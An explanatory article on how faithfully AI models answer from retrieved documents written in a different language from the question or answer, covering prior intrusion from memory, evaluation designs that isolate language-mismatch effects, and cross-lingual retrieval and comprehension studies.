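# Faithfulness of AI answers written in a different language from their sources

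## What a grounded answer is and how its language can differ from its sources

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which determines those likelihoods and leaves a great deal of information in the model's numerical weights, such as capital cities, drug doses and old timetables. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. The everyday word is memory, though the weights contain nothing like a stored page that the model could look up.

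A model's training data is a poor source for a company's current refund rules or a notice posted yesterday. Many services therefore give the model documents along with the question and instruct it to answer from them. A grounded answer is one that should be based on those documents rather than on what the model learned in training.

Sometimes the user uploads the documents. In other services a search component finds them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, the search component compared a numerical representation of the question with one of every passage and returned the closest matches. The system then joined passage and question into one text, from which a generating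 model wrote the answer. Replacing the passages with newer ones updated the answers without retraining.

A model still uses what it learned in training when it answers from retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mattered for the first word, but the model could complete the rest without it.

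Developers try to limit a model's use of memory with instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives typical ones, such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." But an instruction is only more text in the input, so it makes some continuations more likely without blocking the use of memory. Good recall also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a document closely. On the paper's test of grounded answers, two Google models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored almost the same (69.0% and 69.9%), while on questions answerable only from memory they scored 76.4% and 30.7%.

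### Why memory and documents disagree

Suppose a harbour office posts a notice in English that the morning ferry now leaves at 07:40. The model's training text dates from years when the ferry left at 08:00. The model's input then contains the new time, 07:40, while its weights favour 08:00.

This is a knowledge conflict, a term that covers contradictions between a model's memory and a document, and between two documents. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflicts with memory, as in the ferry example. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) notes that misinformation in the training text is another. Memory can also contradict itself if the training text contained several departure times.

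*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments in which Augenstein's group gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. Surprisingly, the passages shifted the output most for facts that never change, and least for facts that change regularly, such as those in a timetable.

Her lecture also reported that when her group collected passages from real sources to check real claims, the passages rarely contradicted what models had memorized. Artificial test sets had exaggerated how often models disregard a passage. The error rate on a test where every passage contradicts the model's memory is therefore a poor estimate of how often a working service makes errors.

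Where a remembered claim does appear in a grounded answer, although the documents contradict it or do not support it, that is prior intrusion.

### Three languages in one exchange

Suppose the question in the ferry example were in Bengali instead of English. The source language is the language of the documents (English), the query language is the language of the question (Bengali), and the answer language is the language of the reply (ideally Bengali). Language mismatch means that the answer language differs from the source language.

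Company help desks are a clear everyday example. Salesforce's *Breaking the Language Barrier in Service* describes one that works in seven languages, including German, from an English knowledge base. The service translates the customer's question into English, searches the articles, writes an answer and translates it back. The company preferred this to translating hundreds of thousands of documents. In *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, Hossain, Subhan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for Bengali-speaking farmers, using about 180 pages of English farming manuals. They tested it on a handful of example questions, which was enough to show that it runs on cheap hardware but not that its answers are faithful.

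The Bengali system translates in separate steps, and the model that composes the answer works in English. Other services give a model the English text and have it write Bengali or German directly. Either way, the customer gets an answer in a different language from its source, but facts can be lost or changed at different points.

An answer is usually in the same language as the query, but it doesn't have to be. Google's NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents, lets users choose the output language. In *NotebookLM Audio Overviews are now available in over 50 languages*, Chen and Fox (2025) imagine students who upload a Portuguese documentary, a Spanish research paper and English study reports, then listen to an overview in the language they prefer.

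Mismatches also arise unplanned. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news to six chatbots with web search, in six languages. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three consumer products about mental health in seven languages. The web address indicated the question's language, or a country where it is spoken, for 46.2% of the pages cited for Spanish questions and 37.6% of those cited for questions in Twi, a language of Ghana. Some pages in the right language have addresses that don't show it, so the true shares may be higher. Both studies' figures count citations and don't measure faithfulness, since a chatbot can report an English page accurately in Twi.

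Twi is a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training models, while English and Spanish are high-resource languages. This difference affects a model's memory as well as its fluency. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tests models on the same question in different languages with no document attached, and describes cases where a model is right in one language and wrong or blank in another. The ferry time a model recalls may therefore depend on whether the traveller asks in Bengali or English. It could recall 08:00, an older time, or nothing at all. If the system supplies two notices that disagree, one in English and one in Bengali, the model may also favour the one in the language of the question. This tendency is called a query-language preference.

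### Faithful and correct are different things

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not they are true, and factually correct if it agrees with the world, whatever the documents contain. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) illustrates the difference with two mistakes. A summary of a passage on climate change is unfaithful if it contains a claim absent from the passage. A statement that the Eiffel Tower is in London is factually wrong regardless of which documents the model was given.

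Suppose the harbour notice says 07:40 because of a misprint, and the ferry still leaves at 08:00. A model that answers "08:00" from memory is correct but unfaithful to its source. The faithful answer is "07:40", which would only make the user twenty minutes early. If the times were reversed, the faithful answer could make someone miss the ferry.

The faithful answer is preferable mainly because the people who run the service can correct a misprint in a notice once a passenger complains. They can't see or correct a time that the AI silently substitutes from memory, and next week the same substitution may replace a time that was right. A reply that reports 07:40 and adds, clearly marked as outside the notice, that the ferry used to leave at 08:00 would stay faithful to the notice and still give the passenger the remembered time.

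Some researchers do not require strict faithfulness in every task. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check machine-written one-sentence summaries of news articles. They separated distortions of what was in the article from additions that had no basis in it, and called true additions factual hallucinations. For instance, one summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. The researchers favoured tolerating such additions where they make a better summary, and reported no consensus in the field. In their results, however, over 90% of the additions were wrong. Models with a better memory than those 2020 systems will add more true information, but it will still not come from the document.

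An answer can also be faithful and score as incorrect. Suzgun and colleagues give the example of a Hindi question about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, while English maritime reports put it at 10–12%. The chatbot was marked wrong because it answered from the English reports it had found, not because it relied on memory. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of company question-answering systems, points to another case, in which the system says the evidence is missing although the question has an answer. Accuracy scores count all such answers as failures, so a fall in accuracy alone is not evidence of unfaithfulness, still less of prior intrusion.

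### Six ways to get the ferry wrong

Suppose the English notice reads, "The morning ferry now leaves at 07:40. On Fridays it may leave from the east pier. Boarding closes ten minutes before departure." A user asks in Bengali when Friday's ferry leaves and what passengers should know. The table gives six faulty replies, written in English for convenience.

| Error | What the user reads | Unfaithful? | Prior intrusion? |
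|---|---|---|---|
| Memory replaces the source | The ferry leaves at 08:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistranslation | Boarding begins ten minutes before departure | Yes | No |
| Unsupported addition | Passengers can buy tickets on board | Yes | Only if the claim comes from memory |
| Omission | The time and the pier, but nothing on boarding | If the gap misleads | No |
| Lost qualification | On Fridays it leaves from the east pier | Yes | Not normally |
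| Wrong language | A complete and accurate reply in English | No | No |

The 08:00 reply is the clearest case of prior intrusion if the time came from the model's memory, but the model could also have misread the source, and the reply alone doesn't show which happened. Suzgun and colleagues give some idea of how common such replacement is. They had three LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers) sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 123 of them, or 8.2%, the chatbot had overridden the evidence it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. That is about 1% of all the answers in the study. The count includes faulty reasoning as well as prior intrusion, and it covers all six languages, whether or not the sources were in the same language as the answer.

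When the error is a mistranslation, the model may have read the notice correctly and still given the passenger the opposite of what it contained. The remembered 08:00 plays no part in this error. The consequences for the passenger are much the same as when the model answers from memory, but the remedy is a better translation, not a firmer instruction to ignore memory.

The ticket sentence is harder to classify. If the claim that this ferry sells tickets on board comes from the model's memory, it is prior intrusion even if it is true, because the notice does not support it. If the model only generated something typical of ferries, the claim may be closer to a guess, and there is no sharp line between a guess and a vague memory. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts true additions in a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document implies only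 when combined with outside knowledge. In the summaries studied, about 9% of sentences on average fell into this class, and about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plain hallucinations. The paper's definitions assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other, so they do not cover the misprinted notice. A true addition still counts as unfaithful when the answer should rest on the documents alone.

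A reply that leaves out the boarding rule adds no claims, and each of its sentences agrees with the notice, so a sentence-by-sentence check will pass it. But the user asked what passengers should know, and a passenger who arrives at 07:35 will find boarding closed. An omission is unfaithful if it changes what a reader would take the document to mean; otherwise the reply is only incomplete. People will disagree about which omissions are unfaithful.

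The small change from "may leave" to "leaves" sends every Friday passenger to the east pier, even on Fridays when the ferry goes from its usual place. Suzgun and colleagues found dropped or misapplied qualifiers, such as "enacted" for "proposed", in 1.5% of the wrong answers in their study, but their questions were multiple-choice, so a chatbot had little opportunity to drop a "may" in its own prose. Memory could cause this error if the model had learned that Friday ferries always use the east pier, but careless reading or writing is the simpler explanation.

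The accurate reply in English is an example of language drift, which *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines as output that departs from the intended language. The reply agrees with the notice, though it may be useless to the person who asked.

### What a mismatch might add

Only two of the six errors, the mistranslation and the wrong-language reply, require a second language. The other four can also occur when an English speaker gets an English answer from the English notice. Some evidence suggests that a mismatch between the languages of the source and the question makes matters worse. In *MLAIRE* (2026), a study of multilingual search, replacing an English passage with one in the language of the question consistently improved the accuracy of answers and made a reply in the right language much more likely. But any of the errors above can lower accuracy,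 so the accuracy result doesn't show which of them the mismatch made more common.

When a model gives a bad Bengali answer from an English notice, the language mismatch may not be the cause, since the model may simply be worse at Bengali. Thoresen and Smart had models answer questions about Wikipedia articles in the same language as the article. One model, Qwen3-14B, produced unsupported content in 2% of its English answers and 26% of its Icelandic ones. Their automatic detector may raise more false alarms in Icelandic, but the gap is large.

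Fidelity drift is the remaining difference, a rise in unfaithful content caused by the language mismatch itself. Testing for it means keeping the model, the facts and the Bengali-speaking passenger the same and changing only the language of the notice. There is drift if the English notice leads to more answers that give 08:00, invent a ticket or drop a "may" than a Bengali notice would. The drift could start when the system searches for the notice, when the model reads it, when the model weighs it against memory or another document, or when the model writes the answer in Bengali.

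## How to isolate the effect of a language mismatch

A model can score lower with Bengali-speaking passengers for reasons other than a language mismatch. In Bengali, it may write poorly, draw on different memorized facts or receive worse search results, and the grader may judge Bengali answers differently, so a low score alone doesn't show fidelity drift.

### Other reasons for a low Bengali score

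*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) had models always answer in English and varied only the language of the passage, so that mistakes in writing another language wouldn't affect the scores. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) asked models the same exam questions twice, once for an answer in words and once for a letter from A to D. Offering four options makes any question easier, but if a foreign-language passage lowers the score only when the model must answer in words, the problem is in writing the answer.

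A model can recall far more facts in one language than in another. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, GPT-4o-mini answered the same factual questions without a document and was right 52.7% of the time in English and 26.1% in Bengali. When a document agrees with what the model remembers, memory therefore helps English answers more, and the English score can be higher even if the model reads the document equally well when answering in either language.

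The search may also return worse passages for one group. For 88% of the Khmer questions in one test set, Qi and colleagues found passages containing the answer only in languages other than Khmer. A language mismatch can itself cause a bad search, but researchers can't tell how a model would have used a passage it never received. To study the answering step, they give the model the right passage directly.

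Grading can distort the comparison in either direction. Qi and colleagues accepted an answer only if it contained the exact expected wording, so they marked some right answers wrong for using a synonym or spelling a foreign name differently. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, exact matching gave lower scores than an LLM judge, by 3.5 points on average in English and 6.6 in Bengali. LLM judges may err the other way by grading some languages too generously, which could hide a real drift. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that judges rated identical content about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a five-point scale, in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in French or Italian.

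### The prior intrusion rate

Accuracy counts all these failures together, so testing whether memory replaces evidence requires a narrower measure. The prior intrusion rate, PIR(S,A), is the share of answers in language A that give the remembered claim when the document, written in language S, contradicts it. If the notices are in English and 18 of 100 Bengali answers give the remembered claim, PIR(en,bn) is 18%.

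A reply of 07:50 is wrong but doesn't count, because it matches neither the notice nor the model's memory. A reply that gives 07:40 and mentions that the ferry used to leave at 08:00 doesn't count either, so searching the answers for "08:00" isn't enough. The questions also need many possible answers, because a model that guesses at random on a true-or-false question will give the remembered answer half the time.

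The rate leaves out prior intrusion in which the remembered claim is neither supported nor contradicted by the document, such as the sentence about tickets on board.

The closest published measure is the Stubborn Rate in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. It is the share of cases in which a model keeps its remembered answer when a document contradicts it, counting only cases where the remembered answer is true. It would exclude the ferry example, where the notice is right and the model's memory is out of date. PIR counts cases whether the remembered answer is true or out of date.

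### The two-by-two design

To separate the effect of the mismatch from the difficulty of Bengali itself, a test needs all four combinations of source and answer language. The model answers the same questions in English and in Bengali, once from English notices and once from Bengali notices. Each question is in the same language as its answer. The rates below are invented.

| | Answer in English | Answer in Bengali |
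|---|---|---|
| English notice | 10% | 18% |
| Bengali notice | 14% | 16% |

In the top row, where the notice is in English, switching the answer from English to Bengali raises the rate from 10% to 18%. This switch changes two things at once, since the model now has to write Bengali and its answer is no longer in the same language as the notice. In the bottom row, where the notice is in Bengali, the same switch removes a mismatch, and the rate rises by only 2 points. Averaging the 8-point and 2-point increases cancels out the mismatch and gives 5 points as the effect of answering in Bengali. The other 3 of the 8 points come from the mismatch.

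The general formula for the average mismatch effect is:

½ × [PIR(en,bn) + PIR(bn,en) − PIR(en,en) − PIR(bn,bn)]

With the invented rates this is half of 18 + 14 − 10 − 16, or 3 points.

The columns give the same result. For a Bengali-speaking passenger, the rate of remembered claims is 2 points higher with an English notice than with a Bengali one. For an English speaker, it is 4 points higher with a Bengali notice than with an English one. The average is again 3 points. Testing only the Bengali speaker would understate the effect of the mismatch, because Bengali notices raise the rate by 1 point on average, which makes the baseline too high.

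The formula adds one of the two cells with Bengali answers and subtracts the other, so anything that shifts both by the same number of points cancels out, such as clumsy writing or a harsh grader. The same holds for the two cells with Bengali notices. Grader errors don't cancel if they depend on the pair of languages, as they might if an LLM judge had to compare a Bengali answer with an English notice. Counting intrusions avoids most of this problem because the judge can check the answer for the remembered claim without seeing the notice.

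The calculation also assumes that reading Bengali and writing it each raise the rate by a fixed amount, whether or not the model does both. Doing both may raise it by more than the sum of the two. If that extra increase moved the rate for Bengali answers based on Bengali notices from 16% to 22%, the formula would give zero even though there was a mismatch effect. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates along with the average.

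These experiments also need many questions. With 500 questions per cell, treated as separate samples, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points, as large as the effect in the example. Using the same questions in all four cells usually narrows this margin.

### Controls for reading

Parallel documents have the same content in each language. Without them, a model might do worse with a Bengali notice simply because it leaves out a detail that the other versions include. Qi and colleagues used XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions whose passages exist in 12 languages, to test every combination of passage and question language. Da Silva and Eicher avoided machine translation by using articles from Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work even in languages with very little online text, such as Fon and Aymara. However, religious articles may be a poor guide to how models handle timetables or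 refund rules.

Another control is to ask about facts from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text is supposed to end. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) uses questions based on news published between June and November 2024. One question, in German, is how much Walmart and ALDI together gave to victims of Hurricane Helene, and the model has to add up amounts from two English articles. Da Silva and Eicher point out that a stated cutoff doesn't prove that a given document was absent from the training text.

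A no-document condition checks this more directly. Researchers ask the question without the passage to see if the model can still answer. GPT-4o got 6.3% of the English XRAG questions right this way. In da Silva and Eicher's much smaller check, of 36 questions, models scored 0.285 out of 1 for word overlap with the expected answer. They also invited models to use prior knowledge in this condition but forbade it in the main prompt, so the missing passage wasn't the only difference. A good answer without the passage may come from general knowledge or from hints in the question, so it doesn't prove that the model memorized the article.

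Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, combined the last two controls. For each model, they kept only questions about facts later than its cutoff that it answered incorrectly in both languages when given no documents. On average, 23.8% of the questions remained.

These controls make it likely that a right answer comes from the document. They are good for measuring reading, or reading and writing together if the answer language also changes. But they rely on facts the model hasn't memorized. If the model has no memorized figure for the hurricane donations, it has nothing to substitute for the figure in the articles, so a low score can't be evidence of prior intrusion.

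The ferry's new time may have been set after the cutoff, but the model has still memorized the old one. A recent fact that updates an older one can therefore produce the conflict researchers need to measure intrusion, while a wholly new fact can't. The filter used by Ki and colleagues would keep the ferry question, since "08:00" is a wrong answer in both languages. Some outdated memories may therefore remain in a test designed to exclude memory, and an accuracy score wouldn't show when the model had answered from one of them instead of the document.

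### Controls for memory

Measuring intrusion requires knowing what the model remembers in each language. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* asked each question three times in each of ten languages, without a document, and took the most frequent answer as the model's memory. It kept wrong answers as well as right ones, because a false memory can also compete with a document.

If the model recalls 08:00 in English but nothing in Bengali, a low intrusion rate in Bengali answers may only reflect the missing Bengali memory. The two-by-two formula doesn't fully remove this problem. If half the questions have no Bengali memory behind them, both Bengali-answer rates, and the difference between them, may fall by about half. The cleanest comparison uses questions for which the model gives the same claim from memory in both languages. These tend to be about well-known facts, so the result may not hold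 for obscure ones.

The researchers then alter a document so that it contradicts the remembered claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) traces the framework for such tests to Longpre and colleagues (2021), and a systematic way of building the contrary evidence to Xie and colleagues (2024). For its factual questions, *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* required the contradicting document to omit the true name or replace it with another. If the model still answers with the true name, it can't have copied it from the document, so altered documents can measure intrusion, unlike the other controls.

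When a model translates a document that was altered to include false statements, it may restore the true facts from memory. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* instructed the translating model to translate the false statements without correcting them, and people then checked the translations.

A model that answers 08:00 when the altered notice says 07:40 may have read the new time and still favoured the one it remembered, or it may have failed to make out the time in the notice and used the only one it knew. Both raise PIR, but only the first shows memory outweighing evidence that the model understood. Testing the same model on parallel notices about an unfamiliar ferry would help to distinguish the two. If it reads those well in both languages, poor reading is a less likely explanation.

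Augenstein's group found that real passages rarely contradict a model's memory, so to estimate how many of its answers are affected, a service has to multiply PIR by the share of its questions that involve such a conflict. If that share is one in twenty, a PIR of 18% means that about nine answers in a thousand are affected.

### What the main designs vary

The table includes one study of summaries, *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It introduced the MEA benchmark, in which models summarise the same 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. The test in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* is called CLEAR.

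| Design | Source language | Query language | Answer language | Document set against memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension gap (da Silva and Eicher) | Varies | English | English | No |
| XRAG with English documents (Liu and colleagues) | English | Varies | Same as query | No |
| Passage-by-question grid (Qi and colleagues) | Varies | Varies | Same as query | No |
| CLEAR (*When Abundance Conceals Weakness*) | Varies | Varies | Same as query | Yes |
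| WALDO (Ki and colleagues) | Fixed pair, one English and one not | Varies | Same as query | No; in one condition the two documents contradict each other |
| MEA (Ryu and colleagues) | English | No question | Varies | No |

XRAG and MEA make the comparison in the top row of the invented example, where the difference was 8 points. They can show that a German answer or summary from English text is worse than an English one, but not how much of the loss would remain if the text were in German too. The comprehension-gap study compares the two notices in the English-answer column, where the invented difference is 4 points, 1 from Bengali notices in general and 3 from the mismatch. XRAG also has a version with half the documents in English and half in the user's language. In that version, Liu and colleagues replaced first the question, then the supporting articles and finally the distracting ones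 with English versions. This helps to locate the difficulty, but it still measures accuracy rather than faithfulness.

Qi and colleagues cover all four cells of the grid, but their passages don't contradict what the models learned in training. Only CLEAR both crosses the languages and uses documents that contradict this learned knowledge, so it is the closest of the six to the test needed for fidelity drift.

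None of these designs uses one language for the question and another for the answer. Existing tests almost never separate the two, although NotebookLM users can do so with a menu setting. A full test would cover all eight combinations of two languages for the source, the question and the answer. The results could help in choosing a repair. If 08:00 appears mainly after Bengali questions, whatever the language of the reply, the wording of the question may be leading the model to give the old time, and translating the question first could help. If it appears mainly in Bengali replies, even to English questions, it may be safer to write the answer in English and then translate it.

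## Finding and reading evidence in another language

Before a model can be faithful to the English ferry notice, a search component has to find it among perhaps thousands of other passages, and the model has to read it. A question in Bengali can make both steps harder.

### How a search crosses languages

Older search programs look for words that the question and the passage share. A Bengali question and an English notice share almost none, so these programs need one of them translated. Many newer systems instead use a multilingual embedding model, which turns any piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, often about a thousand numbers long.

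Developers train the embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its translation, or a question and a passage that answers it. This training, called contrastive learning, adjusts the model so that it produces more similar lists of numbers for paired texts and less similar lists for unrelated ones. If it works, "When does the ferry leave?" gets nearly the same numbers in Bengali as in English.

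The system computes the lists for all its passages in advance and compares the question's list with each of them by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The score is calculated without translating the question. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

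*What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared five embedding models with word matching on three collections, one of which pairs English questions with documents in 26 other languages. The embedding models built for cross-language search consistently did better, and translating the documents into English first added little. Further contrastive training helped most when a model was initially poor at placing translations close together. Results were best for high-resource languages, but low-resource languages and pairs with different scripts gained the most over word matching.

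Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them. It can move the ferry notice from twentieth place to first, but only if the initial search returned it.

### Where the search fails

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Cross-Lingual Cost* that tests based on Wikipedia hide the difficulty of finding evidence in another language, because embedding models train on similar text. They used two government websites from the United Arab Emirates, one with 390 laws and one with travel information, where every page existed in both English and Arabic. They kept one randomly chosen version of each page and also chose the language of each question at random, which gave them all four combinations of question and page language.

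The search returned 20 passages, a re-ranker cut them to five, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, answered in the language of the question. The table shows results on about 1,600 legal questions for two widely used embedding models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5. A search counted as successful if at least one of the 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question | Law | Search succeeded (BGE-M3) | Answer correct (BGE-M3) | Search succeeded (E5) | Answer correct (E5) |
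|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

Multilingual-E5's successful searches fell by roughly half when the question and source were in different languages, in both directions. BGE-M3 had trouble only when the question was in English and the law in Arabic, where correct answers fell from 68% to 30%. On the travel questions, the same language combination hurt BGE-M3 less, reducing search success from 93% to 79%.

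To test whether the embedding model could match a question to a passage in another language, Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to documents in the language of the right answer. The differences between the four combinations almost disappeared, so the search worked well for an English question about an Arabic law when it covered only Arabic laws. It failed when it had to rank Arabic and English passages in a single list.

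In the ferry example, suppose the English notice scores 0.71 for the Bengali question and no other English page scores above 0.60. The collection also contains two dozen Bengali pages about buses and harbour fees, which score 0.74 because they share the question's language and a little of its subject. These pages fill all 20 places, so the model never receives the notice.

A simple fix is to take ten passages from each language. Amiraz and colleagues found that this raised overall search success by about 3 to 5 points with BGE-M3 and about 20 points with Multilingual-E5, with little harm to same-language searches. The rule suits a collection split evenly between two languages, but it's less clear what to do with a dozen languages or a collection that is 95% English.

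Searching the web in two languages helps too. Liu and colleagues took questions that people in Germany, Japan and Spain had asked chatbots and searched Google for each one in the original language and in English translation. A language model judged whether the results contained enough information for a satisfactory answer. For the Japanese users, the Japanese search was sufficient for 61.1% of questions, the English search for 44.3%, and the two together for 68.3%. In all three countries, about three in ten questions still lacked sufficient evidence after both searches.

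### When the right passage is missing

Suppose the search returns a bus timetable and a page about harbour fees, but no ferry notice. The model can say that it doesn't have the information. It can also answer 08:00 from memory, or take 07:15 from the bus timetable and present it as the ferry's time.

If the model answers 08:00, that is prior intrusion, because none of the supplied passages supports the claim. The same model might have answered 07:40 if it had received the notice. The language mismatch led to the intrusion indirectly, by keeping the evidence from reaching the model.

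The size of this effect depends on how often the search fails and how often the model then turns to memory:

extra intrusion = fallback rate × (search failures with a mismatch − search failures without one)

For English questions about the laws, BGE-M3 failed to find the answer 44% of the time when the law was in Arabic and 14% of the time when it was in English. If the answering model relied on memory after one in five failed searches (an invented rate, assumed to be the same for both languages), it would do so for about 9% of questions when the law was in Arabic and 3% when it was in English. Experiments that give the model the right passage can't detect this effect, because they remove the search failures.

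Amiraz and colleagues partly measured what happens when retrieval misses the answer. When none of the 20 retrieved passages contained the answer to a legal question, Qwen was right only 10% of the time with BGE-M3 and 9% with Multilingual-E5. Without any passages, it answered 27% of the legal questions correctly.

So the model didn't behave as though the search had never happened. Irrelevant passages, or the instruction to use only the passages, may have kept it from using what it knew. Or the questions on which the search failed may have been harder to answer from memory too. Asking the model those questions without passages would distinguish the two explanations.

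Low accuracy also doesn't show that the model rarely answered from memory, because the other 90% of answers could include incorrectly recalled details, as well as refusals and details taken from the wrong law. The prompt instructed Qwen to answer from the passages but didn't specify what to do if they lacked the answer.

Some correct answers seem to have come from memory. Qwen could answer 37% of the travel questions without documents. With BGE-M3, the search succeeded for 89% of these questions, the re-ranker kept a good passage in 97% of those cases, and Qwen then answered 88% correctly. Multiplying these three rates gives 76%, but the whole system was right 80% of the time. The researchers think memory probably supplied the other four points, which would improve accuracy but not faithfulness.

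Memory can also be a worse substitute when the question is in a different language from the text in which the model learned the fact. For *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and translated each question into the other 11. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered a question correctly from memory in the article's language, it also answered correctly in another language 62.3% of the time. A model that learned an Arabic law from Arabic text may therefore not recall it reliably when the question is in English. BGE-M3 also failed to find the law most often when the question was in English and the law was in Arabic.

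### Reading the same article in 18 languages

After the search finds the right passage, the model still has to understand it. To measure how well models do this, da Silva and Eicher used 150 of their human-translated articles, with questions and answers always in English. The articles were in 18 languages: English, Portuguese and 16 others, most of them low-resource. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

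The main score was Token-F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, then

Token-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With English articles, the models scored 0.456 on average. With the 16 target languages pooled, they scored 0.078 lower (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), a reduction of about 17%. Da Silva and Eicher call this loss the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap. The score gives partial credit and depends on wording, so the reduction doesn't mean that the models got 17% fewer questions right.

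All five models scored lower in other languages than in English, with drops ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest score on the English articles, so a good result in English is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop in other languages.

The headline figure covers only questions that require inference, synthesis or interpretation. The table below shows the losses for all six kinds of question. The last column gives each loss in standard deviations of the scores for that kind of question, which makes the rows easier to compare.

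| What the question requires | Loss in score | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the text supports a statement | 0.024 (accuracy) | 0.071 |
| Extracting a stated fact | 0.242 | 0.746 |
| Reorganising stated information | 0.166 | 0.807 |
| Drawing a local inference | 0.126 | 0.726 |
| Combining distant paragraphs | 0.063 | 0.475 |
| Interpreting the article's purpose | 0.044 | 0.350 |

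A change of language harms answers about simple facts more than it harms subtle interpretation, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. A question about a ferry time belongs in the second row, where the raw loss is three times the headline figure.

The way the test scores answers may be part of the explanation. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers in this table from the English articles. Suppose the reference answer is "ten minutes before departure". A model given the English notice can copy those four words and score 1. A model given a Fon notice has to translate, and if it writes "ten minutes before sailing" it scores 0.75, even though it understood the notice. This penalty should be largest for stated facts, where copying works best, and absent when the model only has to check a statement, which is the pattern in the table.

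The Portuguese results support the same conclusion. Although Portuguese is a high-resource language, the models lost 0.061 with Portuguese articles. They lost only 0.016 more, on average, with articles in the 16 target languages. A model has to translate an answer back into English from any foreign article, so comparing the target languages with Portuguese removes much of the wording penalty. It also removes any real difficulty the models had in reading Portuguese.

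But differences between languages remain, and some are large. The models' loss was 0.059 greater with Ayacucho Quechua than with Portuguese, 0.048 greater with Aymara and 0.043 greater with Fon. The loss with Swahili was slightly smaller than with Portuguese. Languages with fewer digital resources generally had larger losses, with a rank correlation of −0.594 between resource level and loss.

Several checks suggest that the scoring method doesn't fully explain the gap. Measures of meaning, which penalise rewording less, still showed a loss in lower-resource languages. When English speakers compared pairs of answers without knowing the language of the source articles, they chose the answer from the higher-resource language in 61.6% of 138 decisive judgments. This is modest support, because they agreed poorly when rating individual answers.

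The gap also appeared outside the religious articles in the main test. On a separate collection, FLORES-200, three of the models lost 0.136 on questions that required reorganisation or local inference, and the languages ranked in much the same order. When da Silva and Eicher supplied only the relevant paragraphs from 40 articles, the gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146, so the length of the articles did not cause it.

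### What a poorly read passage leaves behind

A model that gets little from a passage has to answer mostly from memory or guesswork. da Silva and Eicher estimated how much each passage contributed by subtracting the score without a document from the score with an article. English articles added 0.147, Portuguese 0.087, Aymara 0.026, Ayacucho Quechua 0.016 and Fon 0.006, so for these questions a Fon article was hardly more useful than no article.

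That check was small and covered only four of the models. The wording penalty also affects the comparison, because an English article contains the exact words of the reference answer. The check also doesn't show that the models answered the Fon questions from memory, since they could have reached a similar score by understanding some of the article and guessing the rest.

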